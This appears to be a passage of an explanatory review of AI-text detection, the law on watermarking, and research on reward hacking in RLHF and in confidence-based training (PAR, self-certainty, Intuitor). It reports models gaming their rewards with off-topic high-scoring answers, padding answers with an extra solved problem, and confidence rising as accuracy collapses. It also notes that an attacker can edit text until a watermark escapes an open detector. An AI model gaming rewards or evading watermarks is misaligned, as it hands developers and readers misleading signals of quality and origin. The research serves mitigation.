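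A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose the word "meticulous" appears in 1% of human reviews and 10% of AI reviews. In a collection of 10,000 reviews, 190 contain it, or 1.9%. The AI share must be about (1.9 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 10%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. But if the organisers accused the author of every review containing the word, about 90 of the 190 accusations would be false. The word is weak evidence about any one review, and the estimate is good only because chance variation mostly averages out over thousands of them.

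Consistent errors don't average out in a larger collection. For example, if human reviewers start to use "meticulous" more often because they have read a lot of AI text, the estimate will be too high. This was a small problem in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and is probably a larger one now.

### What the law can ask of a watermark

Zhao and colleagues conclude in the survey that watermarks are useful but "not a silver bullet". Even a mark that is easy to remove helps when nobody has a reason to remove it, for example when a developer wants to keep AI-made images out of its training data. But each company can usually detect only its own mark, and people who run open-weight models can leave the watermark out. They also warn that a mark carrying a user's identity could expose an anonymous author. They want laws to "align with the capabilities and limitations of current watermarking technology",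 a phrase they take from an earlier policy paper.

Since then, two major laws have taken effect. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way since August 2, 2026, though systems already on the market had until December 2. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Organisations that publish AI content have a separate duty to disclose it, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. For text, this duty covers only publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility.

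California's SB 942 has also applied since August 2026, postponed from January. It requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting it. It does not cover text, which fits the research showing that text has less room for a mark and that rewriting can remove it.

The EU includes text, but its voluntary code of practice, which has around 190 signatories, makes some allowance for the difficulty of marking it. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because marking can harm the quality of very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*).

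Access to the detectors is harder to settle. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, as of November only eligible groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools could apply to use Claude's text detector, but anyone could check the signed labels on its image files. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people who see marked content can't check it. But an open detector would let an attacker keep editing a text until the detector no longer found the mark. In its rule, California accepts that risk for images, where a well-designed mark is harder to remove.

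Even a correct detection may not settle what a school or an editor wants to know. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the English version will carry the watermark throughout.

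## Reward hacking and rewards from a model's own confidence

### Rising scores, worse answers

RLHF trains a language model to raise its score from a reward model, and reward models make mistakes. Fu, Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when training pushes that score too far in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). In the 2026 revision, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on about 33,000 prompts. Their reward model agreed with the preference data on only about 70% of test pairs.

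At ten points during training, the researchers recorded the reward and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the new answers with those of the starting model. The reward kept rising, but DeepSeek-V3 preferred the new answers less and less often. One model, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, described beaches, spas and snorkelling at length without comparing prices. Another, asked for slides about chips in aerospace, wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae".

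The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice for RLHF. PPO trains a second network, the critic, alongside the language model. The critic takes an unfinished answer and predicts the reward still to come. PPO makes tokens more likely when the reward that follows is higher than predicted, and less likely when it is lower, so bad predictions lead to wrong updates to the language model. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the model.

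### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues propose that the reward used in training should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The upper limit fits their finding that very high scores are a poor measure of quality. The reward model's scores imply a probability that it would prefer the new answer to the starting model's. This probability matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments fairly well up to about 0.8, but not above that. Capping the reward, or penalising the model more for moving away from the starting model, lowered the reward and improved the answers.

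Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the reward model's score r with

σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and r_ref is the score of an answer by the starting model to the same prompt. An answer that only matches the reference earns 0.50. A lead of 2 points earns 0.88 and a lead of 6 earns 0.998, so the last 4 points add only 0.12. At a lead of zero, a small improvement in the score is worth about 100 times as much as at a lead of 6. The model therefore learns quickly at first and later has little to gain from strange answers with extreme scores. PAR averages over ten reference answers by default, but one worked about as well.

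The upper limit also makes the critic easier to train. The critic learns by reducing the square of its error, so an error of 10 points counts 100 times as much as an error of 1, and a few huge rewards can dominate its training. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a discount on later rewards. With their setting of 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too high to be useful. But apart from the KL penalty, the whole reward comes at the end of the answer and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. In the experiments, the critic's error was steadier with PAR.

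The table compares models after one pass through the training data. The win rate is measured against the starting model and adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored out of 10.

| Training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Averaging several reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
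| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Min-max scaling, which rescales all rewards to between 0 and 1, did nearly as well as PAR. Clipping keeps rewards within one standard deviation of a running average. The upper limit therefore rises with the average, which may be why clipping failed. In a second pass through the data, the win rates of min-max scaling and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed high.

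### How much does PAR help?

The 0.1% for plain PPO overstates PAR's advantage for a careful developer, who would test the model during training and keep an earlier version. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version found during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. The reward also levels off during this period, which the developer can use to decide when to stop without extra tests.

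A second set of experiments used conversations about everyday requests. Plain PPO's win rate fell to zero on Gemma2-9B and dropped sharply on Llama3.1-8B, while PAR remained stable on both. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either method, and PAR had no clear benefit. Two of the authors also judged 200 pairs of answers. They preferred the PAR-trained model's answers 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to the language model judge's 68.5%.

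The effect was smaller with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with plain GRPO, but only to about 62% with PAR. DPO, which needs no reward model, reached about 74%. This fits the authors' view that much of PAR's benefit comes from a steadier critic, but it also limits PAR's importance. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that algorithms without a critic now dominate.

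### Measuring a model's confidence

PAR still needs a reward model, and training one takes a lot of preference data. Zhao's group has also tried to get a score from the language model itself. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, where every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p_j, the score at one position is

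KL(U‖p) = −(1/V) · Σ_j ln(V · p_j),

and self-certainty is the average over all positions in the answer. With four tokens at 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is about 0.43. With all four at 0.25, it is zero.

This is a slightly odd measure of confidence because it gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, however unlikely the token is. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. A model that gives one token a 97% probability and the other three 1% each scores 2.08. A model that gives two tokens 49.9% each and the other two 0.1% each scores higher, at 2.42. A model can therefore get a high score by giving most tokens very low probabilities, even if it doesn't strongly favor a single token.

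Kang and colleagues used self-certainty for Best-of-N selection, which means sampling N answers and keeping one. The usual method without a reward model is a majority vote on the final answer. They combined the two by ranking the answers by self-certainty and giving the answer at rank r

(N − r + 1)^p votes.

If p is 0, this is an ordinary majority vote, and if p is very large, the most confident answer always wins. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a sum, and the two it is most confident in give 9 while the other three give 4. With p at 1, the answer 9 gets 5 + 4 = 9 votes and the answer 4 gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so 9 wins although most attempts gave 4.

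On a set of competition maths problems, with 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each, the most confident answer was right 56.7% of the time. Majority voting scored 63.4%, and adding confidence through the ranked vote raised that only to 64.1%. The best p varied with the task and the number of answers, so some of that gain may come from choosing p well. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where no two answers are the same and a vote is impossible. On those tasks it did better than always taking the model's most likely next token, and its advantage grew with more samples.

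Several other confidence measures gave long answers higher scores, but self-certainty hardly changed with length. Kang and colleagues concluded that a model could not raise its self-certainty just by padding its reasoning. However, they tested this only on answers from a model that had not been trained to raise the score.

### Training on confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, took the next step and made self-certainty the reward. Their method, Intuitor, is GRPO with one change. A training step on the smaller models works like this:

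1. The program takes 128 maths problems and has the model write seven answers to each.
2. It computes the self-certainty of every answer from the model's own next-token distributions.
3. For each problem, it subtracts the average score of the seven answers from each one's score and divides by their standard deviation.
4. It makes the tokens of answers with above-average confidence more likely and those of the others less likely, with the usual KL penalty.

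Nothing in these steps depends on whether an answer is right. In ordinary GRPO on maths problems, an answer earns a reward only if it matches the known solution. The table compares the two after training on the same 7,500 maths problems, using two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model and training | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (harder maths) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
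|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| 3B, correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| 3B, Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| 14B, before training | 75.1% | 67.4% | 22.0% | 49.1% |
| 14B, correct answers | 91.7% | 75.8% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| 14B, Intuitor | 92.3% | 77.0% | 30.0% | 56.0% |

In maths, Intuitor did nearly as well as training on correct answers. At 3B, the model trained with Intuitor was much better at code than the one trained on correct answers, although neither had been trained on code. Zhao and his co-authors suggest that Intuitor rewards the whole chain of reasoning, and they found that its models often explained a problem before writing the program. But the advantage in code almost disappeared at 14B. Part of the difference at 3B may also be due to how well the models followed instructions, since in some of the paper's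 examples the model trained on correct answers just copied the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE" or refused to help.

### Can a model hack its own confidence?

Zhao and colleagues tested this by comparing two sources for the reward. In one run, a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 steps, the model being trained learned to solve the given problem and then add a second problem that was already solved. The easy extra text raised its score, answers became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. So the right kind of padding did raise self-certainty, and the model learned to produce it when training rewarded a higher score.

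In the other run, the model being trained scored its own answers, as Intuitor normally does, and this exploit did not appear. The paper concludes that a reward that changes along with the model prevents hacking. The test supports only the claim that such a reward blocked one exploit during a fairly short run. The reward also gives the model no new information about which answers are correct.

Other experiments in the same paper show that the training is fragile. When the researchers raised self-certainty directly, without comparing answers within a group, accuracy rose and then collapsed. The original settings also failed on the 7B model, which solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one. The researchers had to simplify the instructions, lower the learning rate and sample more answers per problem.

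### Gains that fade

A month after Intuitor came out, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, reported that the gains from self-certainty and two similar rewards usually ended after about 20 steps. Performance then declined, sometimes to below where it started. They also checked what the early gains consisted of by sorting the 3B model's answers to about 500 maths problems:

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, any format |
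|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261, so it seems to have swapped the right and wrong answers.) The model gained 28 correctly formatted right answers in the first 20 steps without solving more problems. Training mostly taught it to put its answer where the test checked for it. That is useful, but there are easier ways to teach this, and models already trained to follow instructions gained little.

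This doesn't explain all of Intuitor's results. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, a model that Alibaba had trained heavily on maths kept improving. Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model for two passes through the data, roughly 117 steps, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. Both groups used the same model and maths problems, so the training settings may explain the difference.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better settings would solve the problem. They tuned four settings for each of five rewards that come from the model itself. Self-certainty was among the slowest to degrade and did not collapse within one pass through the data. But tuning mostly changed when the collapse came. Nearly all the settings eventually led to a decline, and even a run that combined the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

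They argue that this happens because such training strengthens a model's existing preferences. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the right one 30% and other answers 20%, and training rewards the most common answer. If each round doubles the odds of that answer, after three rounds the model gives it 89% of the time and the right answer only 7%. The same process would have helped if the right answer had been the most common. He and his colleagues prove that this majority-vote reward drives the model towards the answer it initially gave most often, and they extend the analysis to self-certainty. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related confidence reward, its answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

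Later studies found the same pattern in different forms. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that confidence rewards shortened answers from about 7,300 tokens to 1,049 or fewer within 100 steps, while training on correct results kept them at about 5,300. The models became more confident and more repetitive, and wrote much less of the reasoning that hard problems need. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on two small models until their accuracy on maths problems fell to zero, even as their self-certainty kept rising.

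This is also a practical problem for developers deciding when to stop training. With PAR, the reward levels off while the model is still good, but with Intuitor, it keeps rising through the collapse. To notice the collapse, the developer needs some problems with known answers, though far fewer than for training on correct answers. Intuitor can still be worthwhile with this check. Lu and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on a validation set, and Intuitor raised a 1.5B maths model's average score across 12 tests from 24.0% to 34.5%, compared with 36.1% for training on correct answers.

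### Possible repairs

Zhao and colleagues concede part of the criticism in their paper. They call self-certainty a weaker signal because nothing guarantees that a model's most confident answers are correct, and they say training can collapse if the model starts with too little knowledge of the subject.

Lu and colleagues try to make the signal more reliable. Their method sorts the tokens of each answer by confidence and compares the answers at several levels, from the most confident tokens to the least. It rewards an answer only if that answer wins enough of these comparisons against at least three quarters of the others. On the 1.5B maths model, the final version scored 39.2%, higher than Intuitor's best. It also beat Intuitor's best on the two other models they tested, but by less than 2 points.

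A simpler precaution is to train on fewer problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training was stable on up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. It attributes the collapse to changes that the problems have in common, so a bias learned on one spreads to the rest. Removing this shared part of the training prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Zhao and his colleagues therefore see these rewards as useful for adapting a model to a small set of questions.

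Training can also switch from Intuitor to correct answers before the decline begins. Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model for one pass with Intuitor and then one with correct answers, and it scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with correct answers. Averaging the two signals at every step worked less well, and after one pass the model scored slightly lower than with correct answers alone.
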